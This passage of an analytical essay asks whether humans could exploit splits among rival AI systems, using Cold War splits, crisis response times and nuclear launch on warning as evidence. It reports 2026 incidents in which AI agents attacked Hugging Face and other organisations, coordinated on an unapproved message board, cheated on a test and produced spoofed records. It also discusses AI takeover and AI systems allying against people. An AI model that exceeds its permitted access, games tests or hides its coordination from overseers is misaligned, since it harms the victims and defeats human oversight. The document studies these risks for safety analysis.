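The best-known case is the split between the Soviet Union and China, allies since 1950. According to the CIA's *Mao Tse-tung on Strategy, 1926-1957* (1960), Mao Zedong and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began disputing how the communist movement should conduct its struggle with the West in about autumn 1957. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* reports that a small group of CIA analysts expected the alliance to fall apart before the extent of the split became clear in 1958 and 1959.

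That CIA study is dated August 1960, and a second, *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on World Communist Strategy* (1960), followed in September. Ford's *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split* quotes an official estimate of February 1962 that the chances of avoiding a split that year were "no better than even". Senior diplomats took longer to persuade. In May 1962 George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, expected relations between Moscow and Beijing to ease somewhat, and Charles Bohlen, another leading expert on the Soviet Union, was inclined to agree. By 1963 the estrangement was public.

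Washington made little use of the Sino-Soviet split for another eight years. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on the Ussuri River in March 1969, Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and President Nixon followed in February 1972. The split closed in May 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing and the two governments restored normal relations. At the CNA seminar, the analyst Andrew Taffer argued that the United States had divided the alliance by first applying pressure and later offering inducements.

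American officials moved faster when the Soviet Union fell out with Yugoslavia. In March 1948 Joseph Stalin withdrew Soviet advisers from the country, whose communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, would not take orders. The break became public on 28 June, when the Cominform, an organization of European communist parties, expelled the Yugoslavs. The State Department's planning staff, headed by Kennan, had a paper on how to respond ready within two days, but the first American loan did not come until September 1949. Khrushchev flew to Belgrade in May 1955 to make peace, and in early June the two governments signed a declaration that accepted Yugoslavia's right to its own form of socialism.

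Germany exploited a split between the Soviet Union and the Western powers, and Crawford treats this as a case of selective accommodation by an expansionist power. Britain and France had left the Soviet Union out of the Munich conference in September 1938. German diplomats saw a chance in May 1939, when Stalin dismissed Maxim Litvinov, the foreign minister who had worked for cooperation with the West.

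Both sides then sought an agreement with Stalin. A British and French military mission set out on 5 August 1939 aboard a slow passenger ship and reached Moscow on the 11th. The British delegate had brought no written authority to make an agreement. Hitler sent Stalin a telegram on 20 August, and three days later his foreign minister flew to Moscow and signed a non-aggression pact, with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between the two countries. The pact lasted until Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941.

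Britain and France were rivals in North America and fought a series of wars there from 1689. The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy the English called the Iroquois, at first fought on the English side and suffered badly. In 1701 they made peace with the French at Montreal while renewing their ties with the English at Albany. For most of the next six decades the confederacy had a policy of neutrality, and both empires sought its goodwill with gifts and trade. Other Native nations also played the two empires against each other. Britain took Montreal in 1760, and France gave up its claims on the mainland in the Treaty of Paris of 1763.

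In Mexico, outside conquerors exploited a split between local powers. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men (Kokotajlo, 2020, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*). The city of Tlaxcala had by then been at war with the Aztecs for decades. By June Cortés had heard complaints about Aztec rule from towns near the coast, and in September, after some hard fighting, he allied with Tlaxcala. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521.

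| Split | Began | Outsiders recognized it | Someone acted on it | Closed | Time to recognize | Time left after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | Autumn 1957 | August 1960 | July 1971 | May 1989 | 3 years | 29 years |
| Soviet Union and Yugoslavia | March 1948 | June 1948 | September 1949 | June 1955 | 3 months | 7 years |
| Soviet Union and the West | September 1938 | May 1939 | August 1939 | June 1941 | 7 months | 2 years |
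| Britain and France in North America | 1689 | By 1701 | 1701 | 1763 | Up to 12 years | 62 years |
| Aztecs and their neighbours | Before 1519 | June 1519 | September 1519 | August 1521 | 2 months from landing | 2 years |

Some of these dates are open to argument. A historian could start the Sino-Soviet split with Khrushchev's speech against Stalin in 1956, or end the contest for North America in 1760. Changes of that size would not alter the general finding that recognizing a split took about a fifth of the available time or less. (The count for Mexico starts with Cortés's landing, since he could not have noticed a split before then.) Acting on it took longer. Kissinger's flight came 14 years into the 32-year Sino-Soviet split, leaving almost 18.

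Outsiders quickly recognized the 1948 split between Stalin and Tito because Stalin's side announced it publicly. The Sino-Soviet split began with veiled arguments about doctrine, so specialists had to infer it from texts. Rival AI systems that wanted to hide a dispute from people would presumably leave even less evidence.

### How the weaker party lost its position

The Haudenosaunee were much weaker than either Britain or France, but they did well out of the rivalry between the two empires for about sixty years before losing the advantage in two or three. Once the French army had surrendered, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts and the supply of gunpowder, since no rival could offer more. No Native nation took part in the peace talks in Paris. In 1763 Native nations around the Great Lakes went to war and captured several British forts. London then banned colonial settlement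 west of the Appalachians, so force still won them something, but rival empires were no longer competing for their support.

Poland's position collapsed faster, though neither of its strong neighbours had defeated the other. It had signed non-aggression treaties with Moscow in 1932 and Berlin in 1934 and had kept its independence between them. Twenty-five days after the German-Soviet pact, both armies were on Polish soil. The Polish government did not know about the pact's secret protocol, and even if it had, 25 days would have been very little time to find a way out.

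Tlaxcala sided with the Spanish, who won, but it still lost much of what it had fought for. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke their treaties with local allies and took control of the whole region. Because of their alliance, the Tlaxcalans kept privileges that conquered cities lacked, but they did not become independent.

Yugoslavia and China kept their gains after the splits closed. Yugoslavia had its own army and no Soviet garrison, and by 1989 China had been a nuclear power for 25 years. Neither depended on a promise from its former opponent. People who spent years collecting favours from rival AI systems would be closer to the Haudenosaunee, unless they used that time to gain control of things the systems could not easily take back.

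A closed split is also hard to reopen. During his 2024 campaign, Donald Trump said he would "un-unite" Russia and China, a plan commentators call a "reverse Nixon". CNA's *Russia and China Have Drawn Closer* (2025) describes the two countries as careful to avoid antagonism even in Central Asia, where their interests may overlap. CNA's analysts think the United States could at least prepare the ground for a future break.

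### The conquests as a warning about AI

Kokotajlo used the conquest of Mexico and two other cases to argue that a fairly weak AI system might take over the world. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. In Kokotajlo's view, each conqueror began with a tiny share of the world's resources and a modest advantage in technology and diplomatic skill. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors.

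Kokotajlo was most astonished that the conquerors succeeded while fighting one another. The Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited such divisions and won, and answers that the conquerors were presumably united in the ways that mattered. He expects AI systems to do the same while competing fiercely, which is a version of the claim that they would ally against people.

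The governor of Cuba's attempt to arrest Hernán Cortés in 1520 is probably the closest historical match to the hope that people could exploit rivalry among AI systems, because it set two groups of newcomers against each other, both stronger than the local power. The governor's force landed in Mexico in April. By Spanish accounts, the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, heard of it before Cortés did and exchanged messages with its commander. In late May Cortés marched to the coast, surprised the new arrivals and took the survivors into his own army. Moctezuma had about five weeks to exploit the split. He noticed it and acted, but he was Cortés's hostage and had little to offer that would have changed the result.

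Critics of the essay pointed first to disease. Smallpox killed large numbers of people in Mexico and caused chaos there, and the Incas were suffering a plague and a civil war. After two commenters, Lucy.ea8 and Matthew Barnett, made this objection, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. His better reply is the Portuguese case, which involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted only to hold ports, a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

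Another objection is that the Americas and Europe had developed in isolation, whereas people are building AI systems themselves and can watch them improve. But the British conquered India after more than a century of trade, which suggests that long acquaintance offers little protection. Kokotajlo also wrote that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

The conquests are better evidence about divisions among the conquered than among the conquerors. Cortés won because cities that hated the Aztecs supplied nearly all his soldiers. Kokotajlo imagines a similar war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the advisers end up in charge. If that happens, AI systems could exploit quarrels among people at least as easily as people could exploit quarrels among AI systems.

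### Openings that left no record

The five cases are a biased sample, because historians write about the splits that changed something, and a long split has more chances to do so. Suppose nine in ten splits last a month and the tenth lasts ten years. If the chance that historians write about a split is proportional to its length, the ten-year splits make up 93 percent of the ones they write about. A reader would conclude that splits usually last for years, when the typical one lasted a month.

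Openings that nobody noticed leave almost no trace, and neither do many that somebody used well. Crawford's *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (2008) examines why Spain stayed out of the Second World War in 1940, when German help might have won it Gibraltar and parts of Morocco. A wedge that keeps a country out of a war is easy to overlook because its result is that something did not happen.

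CNA's six cases are a useful corrective because they include failures, but in each one somebody had tried to exploit the split. The alliance data come closest to a complete count, but they record when treaties ended, not how long any outsider had to profit. The cases therefore show that openings can last for decades, but provide very little evidence of how often they do.

### The Sino-Soviet split at machine speed

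The formula for physical and deliberative time gives a rough idea of how a faster split might have gone. Suppose that two of the 32 years between 1957 and 1989 went on steps that no amount of thinking could have hurried, such as moving divisions to the border and withdrawing them again. (The figure is invented, though the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, one of China's conditions for better relations, took nine months on its own.) Everything else was argument, planning, diplomacy and waiting. If both governments had deliberated 50 times faster, the split would have lasted

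2 + 30/50 = 2.6 years.

If China and the Soviet Union had deliberated 50 times faster, and physical steps had still taken two years, their split would have closed in the spring of 1960, a few months before the CIA finished its first long study of the dispute. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted five years, until the autumn of 1962, when senior American diplomats had only recently stopped expecting the two sides to reconcile. Kissinger's 1971 visit to Beijing would have come nine years too late. If the physical steps had taken five years instead of two, the split would have lasted about five and a half years at 50 times the speed, still far too short for the Americans to use.

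Faster American thinking would have changed this, because the United States took almost 14 years to act and the only physical step it needed was a flight. At 50 times the speed, the response would have taken a little over three months.

The calculation treats the split as a task that ends once enough thinking has gone into it, which is only partly true. The Soviet Union and China stayed apart because their interests and their leaders clashed, and faster thinking does not necessarily end such conflicts. Part of the delay was also a wait for new leaders. Mao died in 1976, and the settlement came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985. Rival AI systems might revise their goals with every new version and settle sooner, or they might keep the same goals indefinitely and never go through a comparable change.

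## How long governments and companies take to respond

The United States took almost 14 years to act on the Sino-Soviet split, but it had no deadline, and for much of that time it didn't want to act. A fair test of Premise 3, that human institutions respond more slowly than openings close, needs cases in which people knew that time was short. It also needs to measure all three parts of the response time (noticing, deciding and acting), because published figures often cover only one.

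### What the large data sets record

Political scientists have catalogued confrontations between states for the International Crisis Behavior project. The project's *Version 16* covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021 and counts 1,131 cases of a state in crisis. An older codebook, Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (2003), defines a variable called TRGRESRA, which gives the number of days between a government's perception of a threat and its main response.

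Researchers count the days from when leaders perceived the threat, based on diaries, memoirs and speeches, to when they settled on a response. If the decision date is unknown, the count ends on the day leaders carried out the response. The variable therefore measures how long leaders took to decide, and leaves out the time before they noticed the threat and most of the time they needed to act on the decision.

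The codebook cites the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as an example of a main response. Soviet ships began landing missiles in Cuba in early September. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. He approved the blockade on the 21st, and it took effect on the 24th. By the project's definition the response took five days, or six in the data, which count the day of the threat as day one. The blockade took effect more than six weeks after the first missiles landed, and the American government didn't know about the missiles for about five of those weeks.

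The project also records only crises that leaders recognized, so it leaves out governments that never noticed the danger they were in. A case counts if leaders saw a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high chance of fighting. Leaders would also have less reason to set aside other work for a possible gain than for a threat. For both reasons, governments would probably take longer to use an opening than they took to respond in the project's cases.

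The United Nations Security Council can act on a civil war only after putting it on the agenda, which means agreeing to discuss it in a formal meeting. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) measured how long this took for 276 episodes of civil conflict between 1990 and the end of 2016. Just under 30 percent reached the agenda. The average delay was just over three years, which is somewhat too low because the calculation treats wars still waiting at the end of 2016 as if they had reached the agenda then.

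The Council took up many conflicts immediately, but others only after more than 27 years. In 2011 it met on Libya six days after an uprising there had become an armed conflict, but it took more than ten years to discuss the war in Uganda. Because many delays were near zero and a few lasted decades, the median delay is probably well below the average.

Binder and Golub find that Council members' own interests explain much of the difference in these delays. If a permanent member borders the country at war, the chance that the war reaches the agenda on any given day is 80 percent lower. A war with a one in 500 chance each day would wait 500 days on average, and the same war next door to a permanent member would wait 2,500. Diplomats knew about the wars, so slow detection explains little of the delay. The rules don't explain it either, since the Council's president is supposed to call a meeting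 within 14 days of a request, and any nine of the 15 members can put a war on the agenda without any member being able to veto it.

Larger arms sales by permanent members also slow the process, while civilian deaths speed it up. Binder and Golub find that disagreement among members causes further delay, but *Selective Attention*, a study of conflicts from 1989 to 2019, finds that the Council is more likely to discuss conflicts over which its members have divergent interests. Both findings could be right, because Binder and Golub measure disagreement by how differently members vote in the UN General Assembly overall, not by whether they disagree about a particular war.

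Governments facing rival AI systems could have similar conflicts of interest. A country whose hospitals and power grid run on one of the systems might not want an international body to discuss that system's weakness, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council tends to keep its arms customers' wars off the agenda. An international response could then take years, even if everyone knew about the weakness.

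### Three crises with exact times

The 9/11 Commission reconstructed the American response to the hijackings of 11 September 2001 almost minute by minute. Hijackers took over American Airlines Flight 11 at about 8:14 in the morning. Controllers in Boston realized this at about 8:25 and reached the military's regional air defence centre at 8:38. The centre ordered two fighters to launch at 8:46, just before the plane hit the World Trade Center. They were in the air at 8:53, 39 minutes after the hijacking began and seven minutes after the crash. The 8:38 call gave the military more warning than it got for any of the other three hijacked planes.

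The military had almost no warning about the other hijacked flights. Controllers lost American 77 and thought it might have crashed. It flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone tracking it, and the air defence centre learned it was missing only three minutes before it hit the Pentagon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew by 9:34 that United 93 was in trouble but didn't tell the military until 10:07, four minutes after the plane had crashed.

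On 11 September 2001, official procedure required requests for fighters to go through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon to the defence secretary. Boston controllers skipped these steps and telephoned the air defence centre, where commanders launched the fighters and left formal approval for later. Authority to shoot down an airliner had to come from the White House, and Vice President Cheney gave it between 10:10 and 10:15, after all four hijacked planes had crashed. The order reached the air defence centre at 10:31, but officers there didn't pass it on to the pilots because they weren't sure how the pilots should carry it out.

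The FAA and the passengers of United 93 responded much faster. At 9:42 the FAA's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon. He ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, the first such order ever given, and about 4,500 landed without an accident. The passengers of United 93 were the only people who succeeded in stopping any of the four hijacked planes. They learned from telephone calls that other hijacked planes had hit buildings, voted to act, and attacked the hijackers at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking began.

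Bank regulators had days rather than minutes to respond to the run on Silicon Valley Bank. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were set to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, for a total of about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion over ten days in 2008 from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, so Thursday's withdrawals were about 25 times faster in dollars per day. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised that all depositors would have their money on Monday.

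The supervisors had been far slower before the run. In its own review, published that April, the Federal Reserve reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed the bank's weak risk management and spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to fix it, but the bank failed before they finished.

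In the COVID-19 pandemic, decisions took weeks. The earliest known patients fell ill in Wuhan in the first half of December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January. The independent panel that later reviewed the response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen.

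A few governments acted quickly. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, the day news of the outbreak came out. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first COVID-19 cases within a day of each other, on about 20 January. A week later South Korean officials called in companies that could make tests, and on 4 February they approved the first one. The US government's own test kits proved faulty, and until 29 February regulators required qualified laboratories to get authorization before using their own tests.

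### Why some responses were fast

The table separates the three stages, with noticing measured to the point where the people who could respond knew about the event.

| Response | Noticing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| American blockade of Cuba, 1962 | 5 weeks | 5 days | 3 days |
| Fighters for American 11, 2001 | 24 minutes | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Order to land all aircraft, 2001 | 5 minutes after the Pentagon attack | About 3 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
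| Guarantee for depositors, 2023 | Less than a day after the run began | 3 days | Overnight |
| WHO emergency declaration, 2020 | 2 to 3 weeks | 30 days | Left to governments |

Noticing or deciding usually took longer than acting. Noticing was slowest when the event was hidden, as in Cuba, or when the information had not reached the people who needed it, as for most of the morning of 11 September. Deciding was slowest when several people had to agree about something uncertain.

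Existing legal authority saved governments a lot of time. Since 1991, American law had let the government protect all of a failed bank's depositors in an emergency if the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary agreed. Had Congress needed to pass a law that weekend, the banks would probably have opened on Monday without a guarantee. South Korea could approve tests within days because it had created an emergency procedure after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. On 11 September, nobody below the White House had the authority to shoot down an airliner. Governments can go further and approve specific actions before they are needed.

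Having a single decision-maker also speeds up a response, as Sliney's order shows. But the WHO's director-general had the sole power to declare an emergency and still chose to wait for a divided committee. The power to decide alone saves less time when the person who holds it wants others to share responsibility. The crisis data could provide a better test, because Brecher and Wilkenfeld record whether one to four leaders, five to ten, or more than ten formulated each response.

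Rehearsal matters most for carrying out a decision. Silicon Valley Bank might have borrowed from the Federal Reserve on the Thursday of the run, but it had not tested the procedure in 2022 and could not move its collateral in time. The FDIC had closed 465 banks between 2008 and 2012 and knew how to take one over. Taiwan had set up a command centre for epidemics after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Sliney is a partial exception, since he was on his first day in the job and had no precedent, but his order was simple and the controllers who carried it out landed planes every day.

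These are a few well-known cases, and the three advantages often occurred together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. All of the fast responders were also doing a familiar kind of task. An offer from one AI system to betray another would be unfamiliar, and officials would have to work out whether it was genuine before using any authority they had.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The closest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows how long people took to discover what a large group of agents was doing.

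*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which follows Hugging Face's own timeline, dates the first action that investigators recovered to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, after roughly 17,600 recorded actions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so detection took about two days, and deciding and acting took two more.

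OpenAI, which owned the agents, took longer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI staff found signs of an attack on their own systems and began withdrawing the access credentials involved. On 20 July, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation and learned that it had already done so. They realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

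OpenAI therefore took nine days after the intrusion into Hugging Face's main systems to learn that its own agents were responsible. It might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not gone public. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day, 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen warning signs well before July. If so, OpenAI, much like the Federal Reserve with Silicon Valley Bank, had relevant information and did not act on it in time.

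METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) more than a month later, on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the review did not cover the earlier warning signs.

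Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board that week that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test they were taking. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's totals of more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that joined the attack. The messages averaged about one every nine seconds for the whole week. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 15 working weeks to read them all.

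Investigators presumably searched the messages with software, but that helps only if the records are reliable. METR found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, and false records, like staged quarrels, take time to check.

In two other cases, the people affected or the public learned of intrusions much later. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, that its models had broken into three organizations during tests that went back to April, at least three months earlier. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. If so, some of these intrusions might otherwise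 have stayed hidden longer.

The lags are not directly comparable. OpenAI needed nine days to identify its own agents, while the 84 days also include any time that passed between the company's discovery of the Medicare incident and the government learning of it. Still, Hugging Face noticed first because it was under attack. In a dispute between two AI systems, a government would usually be neither the owner nor the victim, so its position would be closer to Australia's than to Hugging Face's.

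Working out who is responsible can take weeks even when the damage is obvious. In October 2023 something damaged a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. Graves recounts in *Minutes to trust* that investigators recovered an anchor from the seabed and publicly linked it to a Hong Kong-flagged ship 16 days after the damage. She adds that amateur observers often spot such disruptions first, and governments confirm them hours or days later because of secrecy rules and because they need to be confident about who did it. People who want to exploit a conflict between AI systems may need to know who is fighting whom before they can make an offer to either side.

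The invented opening patterns used earlier, which assumed an average of one opening a day, illustrate how these lags could reduce an institution's chance of getting a usable opening. With a response time of four days, about as long as Hugging Face took from the first recovered action to the cut-off, an institution would be nearly certain to get one within a year in either pattern. At nine days, the chance is about 82 percent in the heavy-tailed pattern and 4 percent in the exponential one. At 84 days, it falls to 17 percent and practically zero, respectively. The nine-day figure understates a full response time, because OpenAI had only identified the cause by then and had not yet decided how to respond.

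### Reporting deadlines in law

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, which should shorten the time before officials notice them. The rules differ in speed.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Learns that its model was involved |
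| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |

The EU code is voluntary, but it spells out a duty in the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. The laws also define incidents narrowly. California's definition mostly covers death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so it may exclude a break-in that hurts nobody.

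All three deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems. If all three rules had applied, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August, which are 12, 14 and 24 days after the intrusion. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before any of those dates.

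A deadline can therefore limit how long a company waits to report a known incident, but not how long the company takes to find one. A legislature that wanted companies to find incidents faster would also have to require monitoring. The 84 days in the Medicare incident are more than five times the longest deadline in the table, but whether OpenAI would have missed a deadline depends on when it learned of the incident and whether the incident met the legal definition.

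Reports under these rules go to one government at a time. If an opening involved systems in two countries, officials would have to find out from each other what was happening.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The next exchange was due by November. Beijing described the talks more generally, as an AI dialogue between the two countries.

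The obvious precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the 13-day Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev proposing a settlement, which was a serious delay. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link that would remove this delay in transmission, and it was working by the end of August.

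A direct line between governments is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China declined for political reasons, which better communications equipment would not have changed.

An AI incident would give both governments new reasons to delay. The government whose company had lost control of a system might not want to admit it, and the other might suspect that the report was a cover for a deliberate attack. Each might also hope to exploit the incident alone, since a weakened AI system in one country could look like an advantage to its rival. The channel could cut the time it takes to ask a question from days to minutes, but each government would first have to notice the incident and decide how much to tell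 the other.

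## Nuclear launch on warning and human judgment in minutes

The United States and Russia have spent decades preparing to decide within minutes whether to launch nuclear missiles. Both can *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. American officials usually say "launch under attack", and they expect two different kinds of sensor to detect the attack first. Launch on warning is the best-studied case of people deciding under a deadline set by machines, here the incoming missiles. It shows how quickly an institution can respond (premise 3) and how much judgment people can still exercise at that speed (premise 4).

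### From launch to impact

When a missile takes off, satellites detect the heat of its engines. Duty officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, then report how confident they are that the attack is real. If it might be real, senior officers set up a conference call with the president, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. The president chooses from a prepared set, summarized in a book that a military aide carries wherever the president goes, and reads out a code to prove his identity. The Pentagon then sends the order to the launch crews.

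Most public estimates of how long the early and late steps take come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command. The time the president would have to decide is more disputed. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, expected the president to have three to seven minutes.

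| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | About 1 minute |
| NORAD assesses the warning | About 3 minutes (Blair) |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds (Blair) |
| The president decides | 6 minutes (Reagan), 3 to 7 minutes (Gates) |
| The order reaches the crews and missiles leave their silos | About 5 minutes (Blair) |

The estimates differ partly because some missiles arrive sooner than others. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes. *Munich Security Conference*, a notice from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, also gives this figure. Detection, assessment and transmission take nine of those minutes, leaving 21. Finding the president, connecting his advisers and getting the missiles clear of their silos take up some of the rest. A missile from a submarine near the coast might land in 12 minutes, which leaves three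 after subtracting the same nine.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. Fighter crews took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers at NORAD checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found nothing, and ruled out an attack after about six minutes.

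On 3 June 1980, warning screens at US command posts showed two incoming missiles and then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes because the totals kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The false alarm recurred three days later, and engineers eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

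Gates describes a night in one of these two years when a military aide woke Brzezinski to report 220 Soviet missiles in flight, then called again to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Historians aren't sure which alarm this was.

The best-known case was in the Soviet Union, on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker that received data from new warning satellites, which indicated one American launch and then four more. Within minutes Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars detected no missiles. He later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, and that 23 minutes passed before he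 was sure. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) uses the Petrov case to argue for a balance between logic and intuition, since people in a crisis often decide by gut feeling. Petrov's intuition was good partly because he knew the equipment. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the satellite report alone would have led to a Soviet launch, so Petrov's decision may have mattered less than the popular story suggests.

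On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. The alarm activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could authorize a launch. Norwegian and American scientists had fired the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crew. The operators tracked the rocket for several minutes before they could tell from its course that it was no threat. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after take-off.

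In all these cases, warning officers quickly questioned the premise. But checking the data was their job, and each time they had something to compare it with, such as a second sensor or a rocket's course. No president had to overrule an alarm that his own officers had confirmed.

### Why states keep the option

Supporters of launch on warning point out that the United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose locations an enemy knows, so a president who waits could lose most of them. The option may also deter an attack, because an attacker gains little by hitting silos it expects to be empty. The strike might also kill the president or cut communications with the launch crews, so if the president waits, there may be no order at all. Supporters add that having the option doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The 2022 US nuclear policy review said the country keeps the ability to launch during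 an attack but does not rely on it.

Opponents answer that nobody can recall a missile, and that waiting would sacrifice much less than it seems because submarines at sea would survive. They carry more of America's deployed warheads than the silos do, and could retaliate hours or days later. Weiner (2020), in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, noted that critics have long argued that the silos push a president towards a hasty launch. In *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the campaign group Global Zero proposes ending launch on warning, taking missiles off high alert and phasing out land-based missiles.

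Britain has no land-based missiles. According to The New World's *The brain and the bomb*, about 60 minutes would pass between a prime minister's order and the first launch, compared with 15 minutes under the American procedure. Britain can take this long because its weapons are on submarines that an enemy can't find.

The dispute is easier to see in a formula. Launching on a warning is the better choice only if

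p > C / (C + W),

where p is the chance that the warning is real, C is the harm done by launching at a false alarm, and W is the harm done by waiting when the attack is real. If C is 100 times W, the president should be 99 percent sure. Suppose, with invented figures, that one set of sensors reports a false attack every five years and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. A warning from those sensors is then real about 0.5 percent of the time. If a second, independent set confirms only one false alarm in a thousand, a warning from both is real 83 percent of the time. That is a huge improvement and still far short of 99. Supporters of launch on warning would say that W is much larger than this, because the country might lose its ability to respond. If C is only four times W, 80 percent is enough.

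The deadline applies only to an attack in progress. A researcher quoted in NTI's *Risky Business* argues that the president's sole authority brings little benefit when a decision isn't urgent, and that the rules could require wide consultation in those cases.

### A president for fifteen minutes

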